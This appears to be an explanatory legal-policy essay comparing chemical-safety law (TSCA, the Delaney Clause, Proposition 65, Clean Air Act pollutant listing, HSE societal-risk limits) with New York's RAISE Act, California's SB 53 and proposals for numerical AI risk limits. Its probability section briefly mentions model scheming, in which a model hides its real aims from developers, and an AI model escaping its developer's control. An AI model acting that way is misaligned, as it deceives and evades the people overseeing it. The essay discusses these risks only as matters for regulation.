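Sections 4 and 8(e) of TSCA, under which companies must test chemicals and report dangers, are closer to the AI laws than section 6 is. Most of the AI laws' duties are to assess, publish and report. Section 6, the part of TSCA that people usually mean when they discuss chemical regulation, is a poor comparison because it leads to substantive limits. It also requires much more evidence of risk than sections 4 and 8(e) do.

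Section 4 lets EPA order manufacturers to test a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk when existing data are insufficient. The companies carry out the tests and share the costs. The word "may" is essential because an agency that already had proof of the risk would not need the test.

A dispute over 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA) established how much suspicion is enough. Factories use the acid to make metal soaps and other industrial products, and none remains in the finished products. EPA suspected that it could harm the liver and foetuses. About 400 workers handled 20 million to 25 million pounds of it a year, and EPA thought they might occasionally spill some on their skin. Manufacturers replied that their workers wore gloves, and submitted a survey as evidence.

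In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit required EPA to have only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting the risk, though the industry wanted EPA to show that the risk was more likely than not. EPA could infer exposure from the way factories handled the chemical, without documenting actual exposure, and rare exposure could be enough if one dose might do harm. EPA estimated that an accident could expose a worker to 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or about a teaspoonful for someone weighing 70 kilograms.

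The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Congress required EPA to have more evidence to restrict a chemical under section 6 than to demand a test under section 4, because the test supplies the evidence for the restriction. The court quoted another circuit's earlier ruling, which described EPA's task as demonstrating "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". EPA still had to support its doubts with substantial evidence. The manufacturers had submitted the last test results before oral argument, and the case continued only because the rule still required exporters to file notices.

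Section 4 also lets EPA require tests without any suspicion of harm if companies produce a chemical in substantial quantities and either large amounts enter the environment or many people come into contact with it. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990) describes a Fifth Circuit decision that generally upheld such a rule for cumene, an industrial solvent. The industry lost its challenge to EPA's estimate of how much cumene escaped into the air but won on releases into water.

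In 1993 EPA set numerical thresholds for these terms. It treated production as substantial at a million pounds a year, and exposure as substantial at 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public. These thresholds are the closest equivalent in chemical law to the AI laws' threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Both use scale as a reason to look for danger before anyone has found it. But EPA must apply its criteria to each chemical and defend the result, while a developer can check its own records to see whether it has crossed the computing threshold.

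Since 2016, the U.S. Code has also let EPA require new information by order, without a full rulemaking, if the agency determines that the information is necessary for a risk evaluation. The test is whether the information is useful, and New York's AI office must apply a similar test before it adds reporting requirements.

### Duties to report

Section 8(e) of TSCA applies without any finding by EPA. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk, unless it knows that EPA already has the information. The company must report even if it isn't sure that the conclusion is right and nobody has fallen ill yet.

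The best-known enforcement case concerned PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. EPA alleged that DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker's blood to her foetus, but did not report it. DuPont settled in 2005, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects. EPA did not have to show that PFOA had injured the child, because the alleged offence was failing to report the information.

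In some ways, section 8(e) requires more of a company than the AI laws' incident rules, most of which apply only after a death or injury. Suppose a developer's test showed that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A duty modelled on section 8(e) would require the company to tell the state immediately. Under the three AI laws, the company could wait and disclose the result in its next summary of internal-use assessments to the state, or in a transparency report on the day of release.

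| Duty | What triggers it | Must an agency make a finding first? |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA section 4, suspicion of harm | A more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| TSCA section 4, scale of use | Substantial production, with substantial release or exposure | Yes |
| TSCA section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | No |
| AI framework and assessments | Computing power and revenue above the statutory thresholds | No |
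| AI incident report | An event of a listed kind | No |

Besides the missing agency finding, the similarity to section 4 is weaker in two ways. AI developers choose their own tests, and two developers may publish summaries that nobody can compare. EPA, by contrast, specifies how companies must test. For EHA, it required a 90-day study with graduated daily doses and a separate study in pregnant animals, so that it could compare the results with those for other chemicals.

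The other difference is that a bad result under section 4 can give EPA the evidence to restrict a chemical under section 6, while a bad result under the AI laws can lead to a limit only if the company has promised one in its framework. This is because the legislatures required companies to produce information but created no power to act on it. A single sentence in New York's original bill would have created that power.

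### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the ban in section 1421(2). It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause required appropriate safeguards against the same risk. The bill combined a harm threshold, set at that time at 100 casualties or $1 billion, with a judgement about whether the risk of reaching it was acceptable.

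No agency had to make a finding before the ban applied. The developer would have judged the risk itself before deployment, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. The bill didn't state a standard of proof, so the state would presumably have had to prove each of these points on the balance of probabilities:

- The company was a large developer, meaning that it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models.
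- It had deployed the model or was about to. The bill counted the company's own use as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.
- Deployment would create a risk of critical harm through a listed kind of weapon or through crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.
- The risk was unreasonable.

The state would not have had to show that anybody had been hurt or that the company knew of the danger. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* puts the ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which means liability regardless of how careful somebody was. The label fits insofar as the state did not need to prove knowledge, but it is misleading because a developer that had reduced the risk to a reasonable level would not have broken the rule.

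A court would have had to interpret "unreasonable", and it would probably have started by weighing costs against risks, as in tort law. Suppose a safeguard halves the annual chance of an incident that would kill 1,000 people, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. It prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year. If the court valued a life at $10 million, the safeguard would be worth $500,000 a year, so leaving it out to save $100,000 would look unreasonable, but leaving it out to avoid a $50 million loss might not. The court could instead have followed the 2016 version of TSCA and ignored costs, but the bill contained no instruction to do so.

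The calculation is simple, but nobody could have supplied the first number with much confidence. EPA can measure the asbestos fibres in a factory's air and estimate their potency from decades of data on deaths. The state would have had test results from one model and expert testimony about how criminals might use it. It would also have faced stricter review than EPA does. A court reviewing an EPA rule decides only whether substantial evidence supports it, whereas a trial court would have weighed the state's evidence itself.

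For misuse by humans, the bill's "probable consequence" condition would also have made the ban harder to apply. A one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths might be unreasonable on the tort balance, since the expected number of deaths is 10, but few people would call the disaster probable. A literal reading of the condition would have excluded many of the unlikely but enormous disasters that the bill's supporters feared most.

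The state would have had some advantages over EPA. It could have sued over a single model without years of rulemaking and asked for an injunction, a court order to stop the deployment. The bill also required the developer to give the state its unredacted safety protocol on request and to keep, until five years after deployment ended, records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. An injunction would still have come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights, because other people would have copies.

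### Support, opposition and repeal

The state senate passed the bill 58 to 1, and the assembly passed it 119 to 22. Supporters thought the ban required very little of companies, since a company has no good reason to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. They also pointed out that the bill covered only a handful of companies, and that complying would cost them a tiny part of their spending.

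Opponents attacked the bill as a whole more than this clause. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". That was wrong about nearly all of them, because the bill would not have applied to a startup until it had spent more than $100 million on computing.

Developers had a better objection, which was that "unreasonable" is vague. A company might have learned what the word meant only when a judge ruled against it, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Negligence law is similarly vague, but ordinary businesses can consult a long history of cases about ladders, cars and medicines. The first AI developer in court would have had almost no precedent to consult. A developer might have withheld a useful model out of caution, although the legislature presumably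 wanted some caution about models that could harm 100 people.

Gluck notes that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, included a similar ban before Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 left the ban out, and New York's amendment followed SB 53 by deleting New York's own.

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) removes the deployment ban by replacing the article with one that has no such clause. It also drops the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the power to seek an injunction, and the requirement to keep tests that outsiders could repeat. It cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level.

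The loss of the ban was easy to miss. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists three changes, to the act's scope, penalties and starting date, and omits the ban's removal. The firm correctly adds that the core transparency requirements remain largely intact, but this doesn't cover the ban because it was not a transparency requirement.

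The ban may have been in effect for about a week. The original act became law on 19 December 2025 and was to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce the ban in between.

The legislature gave no reason in the amendment's findings for removing the ban. It did write that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is close to the reasonableness test it was deleting, but a finding creates no duty, so the attorney general can't sue a developer for failing to take that care.

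## Size of disaster against chance of illness

OSHA and EPA usually judge a toxic substance by an exposed person's chance of illness over a career or lifetime, while the AI laws quantify only the harm from a single event. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same number of deaths.

### Two ways to count

Suppose 10,000 workers handle a solvent that gives each of them a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer over a 45-year career, which is OSHA's benchmark from the Benzene decision. OSHA could act on that risk, which amounts to ten expected deaths. The U.S. Supreme Court said that more than a million Americans breathed some benzene at work in the 1970s. If a million workers faced the solvent's risk, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. The solvent still would not pose a catastrophic risk under these laws, even if a frontier model had designed it, because the deaths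 would not result from a single incident.

An attack with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 60 people has an expected toll of 0.006 deaths a year, about a 37th of the solvent's. Spread evenly over roughly 39 million Californians, that is about 1.5 chances in 10 billion per person per year, or seven in a billion over 45 years. OSHA's benchmark is more than 100,000 times higher, but the attack is large enough to pass the threshold in all three AI laws.

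If one incident a year killed 51 people, each Californian would have about six chances in 100,000 of dying in such an incident over 45 years, which is below the benchmark of one in 1,000. Reaching the benchmark would take roughly 870 deaths a year.

| Case | Expected deaths a year | One person's chance over 45 years | Reaches one in 1,000? | More than 50 people in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
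| Solvent, 10,000 workers | 0.22 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Attack that kills 60, one in 10,000 a year | 0.006 | 7 in a billion | No | Yes |
| Incident that kills 51, every year | 51 | 6 in 100,000 | No | Yes |

These comparisons depend heavily on who counts as exposed. Benzene workers are a known group breathing the same air, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack could be almost anyone, including people outside California. Averaging over a whole state makes each person's risk look tiny. If the attack could only hit one building with 100 people in it, each of them would have a 60% chance of dying if it happened. Over 45 years that comes to 2.7 in 1,000, which is above OSHA's benchmark. The comparisons also depend on the benchmark. EPA uses one in a million for consumers and bystanders, and the risk from the yearly incident with 51 deaths would be about 60 times that.

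### Putting a price on a casualty

The harm thresholds in the AI laws equate one casualty with $20 million of property damage. Federal agencies have their own figure, the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

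The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, 50 deaths are worth $710 million, and it would take about 70 deaths to match $1 billion. The casualty threshold is therefore somewhat easier to reach than the property threshold, at least for deaths. The gap will probably shrink, because the federal figure rises most years and the definition does not adjust the $1 billion for inflation. If the federal figure kept growing at its recent rate of about 3.5% a year, it would reach $20 million around 2035, and 50 deaths would then be worth $1 billion.

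Injuries complicate the comparison. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values a "serious" injury at about a tenth of a death. By that measure, 51 serious injuries are worth about $76 million and 51 deaths are worth $724 million, but both exceed the AI laws' threshold by one person.

Agencies also disagree about how much to value different people's lives. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) discusses the Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposal to double the value for children. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has spent much of his career on these estimates, told the commission that its approach had "no sound rationale". Doubling the transport figure would give $28.4 million, which is above the AI laws' ratio of $20 million. That ratio is therefore in a plausible range for deaths.

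### Why a regulator might care about size

Many people consider one accident that kills 100 people worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each, and some regulators of dangerous industrial sites agree. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls this concern societal risk. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, explains the term as "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

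Analysts measure societal risk with a graph called an F–N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Imagine a chemical plant with three possible accidents:

- a leak that kills 5 people, with a frequency of one in 100 a year
- a fire that kills 60, at one in 2,000
- an explosion that kills 600, at one in 50,000.

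The analyst adds the last two frequencies to get the frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people, about one in 1,900 a year. Repeating this for every value of N produces the curve.

A regulator can then draw a limit on the same graph. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes a limit for societal risk under which an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The imaginary plant would exceed this limit. California's legislature chose almost exactly the same number of people 24 years later, although HSE counted only deaths and there is no sign that the legislature borrowed the number from HSE.

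Analysts usually extend such a limit to other death tolls by drawing a straight line on logarithmic scales. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the toll, the limit for 500 deaths is one in 50,000 a year, and the expected toll at the limit stays at 0.01 deaths a year. If the line is twice as steep, the limit for 500 deaths is one in 500,000 a year. A regulator would choose the steeper line if it thought the expected toll understated how bad large disasters are.

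The attack that kills 60 people would be below HSE's limit, which is about one in 6,000 for that many deaths on the shallower line. But under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a site whose risk is between intolerable and broadly acceptable must still show that it has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE uses separate diagrams for individual and societal risk, so an operator has to consider both. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, write that HSE clearly defines the boundaries for risk to individuals but only "gives guidance" on risk to groups.

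One good reason to look at the group as well as the individual is that losses can be correlated. If 10,000 workers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of dying, about ten will die, and the chance of more than 50 deaths is negligible. An event with a one in 1,000 chance of killing all 10,000 has the same expected toll, but hospitals and insurers could not plan for it in the same way. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how insurers already sell some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn a high yield but lose their money if a predefined disaster happens.

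Another reason is that some disasters can't be reversed. OSHA could tighten its benzene limit after workers had fallen ill, and the new limit protected later workers. But nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, and a model that has escaped its developer's control may be just as hard to recall.

The individual benchmark fails for the largest disasters. If an event that would kill everyone on Earth had a one in 45,000 chance of happening each year, each worker's risk over a 45-year career would be about one in 1,000, the same as from the solvent. But the expected toll would be about 180,000 deaths a year, and the rule could not be revised after the event because no one would survive it.

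### Harm size in other US laws

US law used the size of an incident as a trigger long before the AI laws. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. The Treasury can't certify an attack as terrorism unless insured losses exceed $5 million. Federal payments begin only if losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year, and the programme's coverage stops at $100 billion.

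Nuclear law is a closer parallel because it sets thresholds for both casualties and money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which takes away some of a reactor operator's legal defences when victims sue. The commission's rules require a substantial release of radiation and substantial harm outside the site. The harm is substantial if five people die or are hospitalised within 30 days, or if there is $5 million of damage. As in the AI laws, a person in hospital counts the same as a person who has died. The commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify.

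A federal law on violent crime uses an even lower number, defining mass killings as "3 or more killings in a single incident". The definition helps determine when the attorney general may assist a state or local investigation.

Officials apply all of these numbers after the harm has happened, when they can count the deaths and losses, so they don't need to estimate a probability. AI developers have to apply the numbers in AI laws in advance. The nearest federal example of a test applied in advance is a 2013 executive order on cybersecurity, which required the Department of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". The order set no numerical threshold for the size or likelihood of those effects.

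### Size alone cannot rank risks

A single model might pose two risks. The first is an attack that would kill 60 people and has a one in a million chance of happening each year. The second would kill 45 people and injure no one else, and has a one in ten chance each year. The second has an expected toll of 4.5 deaths a year, 75,000 times that of the first, but only the first is above the harm threshold. If a court decided that a one in a million chance was too small to be material, the AI laws would not require the company to assess either risk.

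This matters less for a reporting duty than it would for a ban, since a company can choose to report on both risks. But companies have a limited number of skilled testers, and the law gives them a reason to spend those testers' time on the rarer disaster.

AI companies had a similar problem before any of these laws existed. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) criticised developers for focusing on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paying too little attention to how likely that was. They argued that this can make safeguards too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model or society may improve its defences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found much the same practice in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They also warned that it makes safeguards harder to justify, since a developer can't tie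 them to a particular accident.

### Proposals for a numerical limit

Other industries set limits on probability. Koessler and her colleagues cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, found that government agencies in those industries commonly define the acceptable risk and that companies must show they stay within it.

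Several writers want similar limits on the chance of harm from AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the board of a single central AI project set acceptable risk levels for its models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors by requiring that large core meltdowns happen less than once in 10,000 years. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, including systems that avoid collisions or sort emergency patients. It says that no major jurisdiction has begun to set these rates and that engineers should not set them alone.

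The most specific proposal came in August 2026 from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors estimate the existential risk each company poses, with a limit of, for example, 1% a month. The group calls this its best guess at the ideal system but concedes that it "may be difficult to execute competently".

One percent a month is a very high limit by the standards of other industries. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five such companies would together have a 45% chance, if their risks were independent. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year. That is about 11 million times lower than one company's yearly risk at the limit,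 and it would still mean about 80 expected deaths a year worldwide.

The AI Futures Project can reply that a 1% limit would be a large improvement over full-speed development. Its worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% over 18 months of such development, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026).

Gan's paper also shows that total risk can vary widely under the same monthly limit. The limit in its main scenario is about 5% a month, which over 30 months would allow up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. In the simulations, a lab that does safety research first and develops its models later has a total risk of 2% or 8%, depending on how productive the research is, because it stays well below the limit most of the time. A cap on cumulative risk would limit the total directly. But Gan bases the scenario's numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgements and assumes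 that somebody can measure the monthly risk.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The main objection to all of these proposals is that they rely on that assumption. Aircraft engineers check that a failure is rare enough by testing components and combining the results, rather than by flying a billion hours. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers have no comparable list of components with known failure rates, and a terrorist who fails with one approach will try another.

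There is also very little history to learn from. Koessler and her colleagues point out that estimates for AI have to rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable than accident records. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that loss of control, and even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, "lack agreed evaluation methods".

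With so little data, the answer depends heavily on what the assessor already believed. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* makes this point about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, the paper's author might only lower the probability of scheming to about 3%.

Two assessors can reach different conclusions from the same test results if they start with different estimates of the risk. Suppose one begins with a 30% probability that a model is dangerous and the other begins with 1%, and the results are ten times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. The first assessor's estimate falls to about 4% and the second's to about 0.1%. Under a limit of 1%, the model fails with the first assessor and passes with the second, although neither has made a mistake.

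Companies would also have a reason to prefer the second assessor. Koessler and her colleagues accept that numerical limits may encourage artificially low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors and dividing a disaster into steps, with a different assessor for each. For a biological attack, the steps might run from having the idea to releasing the weapon. This makes it harder to produce a dishonest estimate, but small differences at each step can greatly change the overall estimate. If five assessors each put the chance of success at their step at 20%, the attack's estimated chance of success is about 3 in 10,000. If they each put it at 30%, the estimate is about 24 in 10,000.

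For now, they recommend that a company choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to choose the level. This compromise seems more realistic than a strict numerical limit, which would probably lead to disputes about assessors. It would also make companies state a judgement they already make in private, since anyone who releases a powerful model accepts some chance of disaster. If a company had to publish that chance, a regulator could ask why it was one in 100 rather than one in 100,000.

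## Earlier laws in which the legislature set the trigger itself

Long before the AI laws, lawmakers regulated some risks without requiring the agency's finding. Congress barred cancer-causing food additives in 1958, however small the dose, and in 1990 it wrote a list of 189 air pollutants into the Clean Air Act. In 1986 California's voters required a business to warn people about listed chemicals unless it could prove that the risk was insignificant. All three laws avoided the kind of burden that has slowed OSHA, but disputes about evidence still arose at a later stage.

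### A list of 189 air pollutants

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, EPA had to decide that a pollutant was hazardous, assess its risks and then limit emissions with "an ample margin of safety" for public health. Carcinogens were especially difficult because, for many of them, EPA could not identify a concentration that posed no risk. By 1990 it had listed eight pollutants and finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary Title III* includes an estimate that toxic air pollution may have been causing 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths a year at the time.

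In 1990 Congress listed the 189 pollutants in the statute, so EPA no longer had to show that any of them was dangerous before regulating it. Congress also changed the basis for the limits, requiring EPA to group industrial plants into categories and make each plant match what the cleanest plants in its category already achieved. In a large category, the minimum standard for existing plants is the average of the best-performing 12%. If an industry has 100 plants and the best 12 emit an average of 2 kilograms of a pollutant per tonne of product, the other 88 have to cut their emissions to about 2 kilograms per tonne. EPA can calculate that figure from emissions data, without estimating how many people the pollutant makes ill.

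These standards apply mainly to "major sources", plants that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Tonnage, like computing power in the AI laws, is fairly easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A plant that emits 11 tons of a mildly toxic solvent is a major source, while one that emits nine tons of a potent carcinogen may not be.

EPA began issuing standards much faster. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006) counts 96 standards covering 158 industries, all issued between 1993 and 2004, or about eight a year. But EPA met the deadline for only four of the 158 industries and was more than two years late for 63. Small sources, such as dry cleaners, together emitted more than major ones, but EPA was much further behind on them, with standards for 16 of 70 categories by April 2006. EPA no longer had to prove a risk, but it still had to study each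 industry, and the programme's share of clean air funding fell from 18% or 19% in the early 2000s to 12% in 2005.

It is unclear how much illness the standards prevented. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements in Air Toxics Emissions Data Needed to Conduct Residual Risk Assessments* (2007) concludes that emissions had fallen and that the standards had helped, but calls the reliability of the emissions data uncertain. GAO found that EPA had no reliable data on how much it had reduced the risk. The new approach is probably at least part of the reason, since an agency that doesn't have to estimate a risk before regulating has less reason to collect the data it would later need to measure the reduction.

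Congress required EPA to review, within eight years of issuing each technology standard for major sources, the cancer risk that remains for the person most exposed. If that person's lifetime risk is one in a million or less, EPA need not do anything more. If it is above one in 10,000, EPA generally has to reduce it. If it is in between, such as 40 in a million, EPA considers cost and feasibility before deciding whether to reduce it.

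EPA had finished only eight of these reviews by June 2007, and its Office of Inspector General warned that unreliable data could lead the agency to overestimate or underestimate the danger. A similar problem had held EPA back before 1990, but this time factories were already using the controls while EPA worked on its estimates. Under OSHA's system, workers have to wait for the stricter limit while the agency builds its case.

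Risk also matters for changes to the list. Anyone may petition EPA to remove a pollutant, but EPA can agree only if there is "adequate data" to determine that the substance is not reasonably likely to cause any adverse effects. EPA removed four substances between 1996 and 2005, including the solvent methyl ethyl ketone.

Adding a pollutant should be easier, because EPA needs to find only that the substance "may present" a threat to health. Yet the agency has added just one since 1990, the solvent 1-bromopropane in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO observed in 2006 that EPA waited for petitions instead of looking for new chemicals itself, despite evidence that harmful ones remained unregulated. Because Congress wrote the original list, EPA didn't have to prove that those 189 pollutants were dangerous, but the list didn't protect people from pollutants that Congress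 hadn't named.

Companies can also avoid the strictest rules by keeping their emissions below the tonnage threshold. In 2024 EPA stopped plants that emitted any of seven especially persistent pollutants from leaving the major-source standards this way. Congress repealed that rule in June 2025. Supporters of the repeal said it would give companies a reason to cut emissions, while opponents feared that plants would pollute more once the stricter standards no longer applied. Both effects are plausible, because a plant emitting 12 tons has a reason to cut to nine, but a plant that could easily cut to two may have no reason to go below nine.

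### The Delaney Clause

Under the Delaney Clause, an additive can never count as safe once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found that it can "induce cancer" in people or animals. The FDA doesn't have to show how much of the additive people consume or how likely they are to fall ill. Congress applied the clause to food additives in 1958, colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

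Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary then responsible for the FDA, defended the rule in 1960 by saying that nobody could tell him how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. He said that if scientists found a sound way to do it, the government would ask Congress for the power to permit small amounts.

By the 1980s the FDA thought it could estimate the risks well enough, and in 1986, without waiting for Congress, it approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, under which the law does not concern itself with trifles, and proposed to disregard lifetime risks below one in a million. If all of the roughly 240 million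 Americans alive then had used the dyes as heavily as the panel assumed, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been at most about 0.01 from the orange dye and 27 from the red.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that these risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Earlier that year, the same court had held that the Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" left EPA free to accept some risk. The Delaney Clause was different because Congress had let the FDA weigh exposure and other factors for every danger except cancer. The court also rejected the FDA's argument that a dye does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense if the risk to people is trivial.

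The judges suggested why Congress might have wanted such a rigid rule. Cancer frightened the public, and several legislators thought food and lipstick could do without particular colours. But the judges noted that the rule could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a one in 20 million risk might switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and has a one in 10 million risk.

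EPA tried the same argument for pesticides. It could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops if the benefits outweighed the risks. Residues could then pass into processed food up to the limit for the raw crop, but above that limit they counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. If EPA allowed 10 parts per million on raw grapes, raisins with 9 would be legal but raisins with 12 would not, even if the risk from both was tiny.

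In 1988 EPA decided to keep allowing excess residues of four carcinogenic pesticides because it considered the risk *de minimis*. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set the decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). EPA had cited a study suggesting that a strict reading of the law could ban some pesticides while permitting more dangerous ones that did not become concentrated during processing. The court replied that only Congress could adopt a more sensible system.

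The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might now face a ban. In 1996 Congress removed all pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive. The new standard for both raw and processed food is "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a congressional report equated with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. EPA therefore had to return to estimating risks, this time with extra protection for infants and children. The House passed the change 417 to 0.

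The Delaney Clause still covers food, colour and animal-feed additives, although many newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it (Turner, 1998, *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*). In January 2025 the FDA relied on the clause to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism does not occur in people. The FDA had barred the dye from cosmetics on similar grounds in 1990 but took another 35 years to act on food, even though the ban is supposed to follow automatically from a finding that an additive causes cancer.

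Companies could also argue about what the clause covered. In a 1984 case, a federal appeals court let the FDA approve the dye Green No. 5 because the dye as a whole did not cause cancer in animals, although an impurity in it did. When a statute attaches a fixed consequence to a definition, disputes tend to center on the definition. In the AI laws, the terms likely to be disputed are "single incident" and "materially contribute".

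### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 requires a warning, so it is closer to the AI laws than a ban on additives is. The state lists chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm, and a business must warn people before exposing them to a chemical that has been on the list for at least a year. Under section 25249.10 of the California Health and Safety Code, the business doesn't have to warn about a carcinogen if it can show that the exposure "poses no significant risk", assuming it lasts a lifetime.

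State regulations set that level at one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. Suppose the best estimate is that 40 micrograms of a chemical every day for life would cause four extra cases per 100,000 people. If risk is proportional to dose, the level is 10 micrograms a day, and a product that exposes its users to 8 micrograms a day needs no warning. The state has published a daily amount for many chemicals, but businesses must calculate it themselves for the rest.

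For chemicals that harm reproduction, the business must show that even 1,000 times the exposure would have no observable effect. If scientists see no effect at 500 micrograms a day, the exemption covers exposures of up to 0.5 micrograms a day.

The phrase "no significant risk" resembles the wording of the Benzene decision, but here the business has the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The risk level is also stricter, at one in 100,000 compared with the one in 1,000 that OSHA treats as clearly significant. The law firm Hunton, which advises businesses, calls the standards "exceptionally difficult to meet".

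Some businesses have proved that they are exempt from Proposition 65's warning requirement. Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Of Appeal Upholds “Safe Harbor” Exemption From Prop 65 Warnings* describes a 2015 decision in favour of companies that sold fruit products containing traces of lead. Roasting coffee beans produces acrylamide, a listed carcinogen, and in 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had not proved their exemption. The state health-hazard agency reviewed the evidence on coffee and cancer, and in 2019 it exempted coffee by regulation. In this case an agency did have to make a finding, but it did so to remove the duty to warn.

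The burden of proof gives businesses a reason to warn about harmless products. If a label cost $5,000, a safer ingredient $50,000, and proving the exemption in court $500,000, a company sure its product was safe would still choose the label, unless the label drove away enough customers to make the safer ingredient worthwhile. Ignoring the law is risky because private plaintiffs can sue and recover their legal fees. Farella Braun + Martel notes that the California Supreme Court has acknowledged that the result can be "over-warning". Some companies have challenged the warnings as compelled speech.

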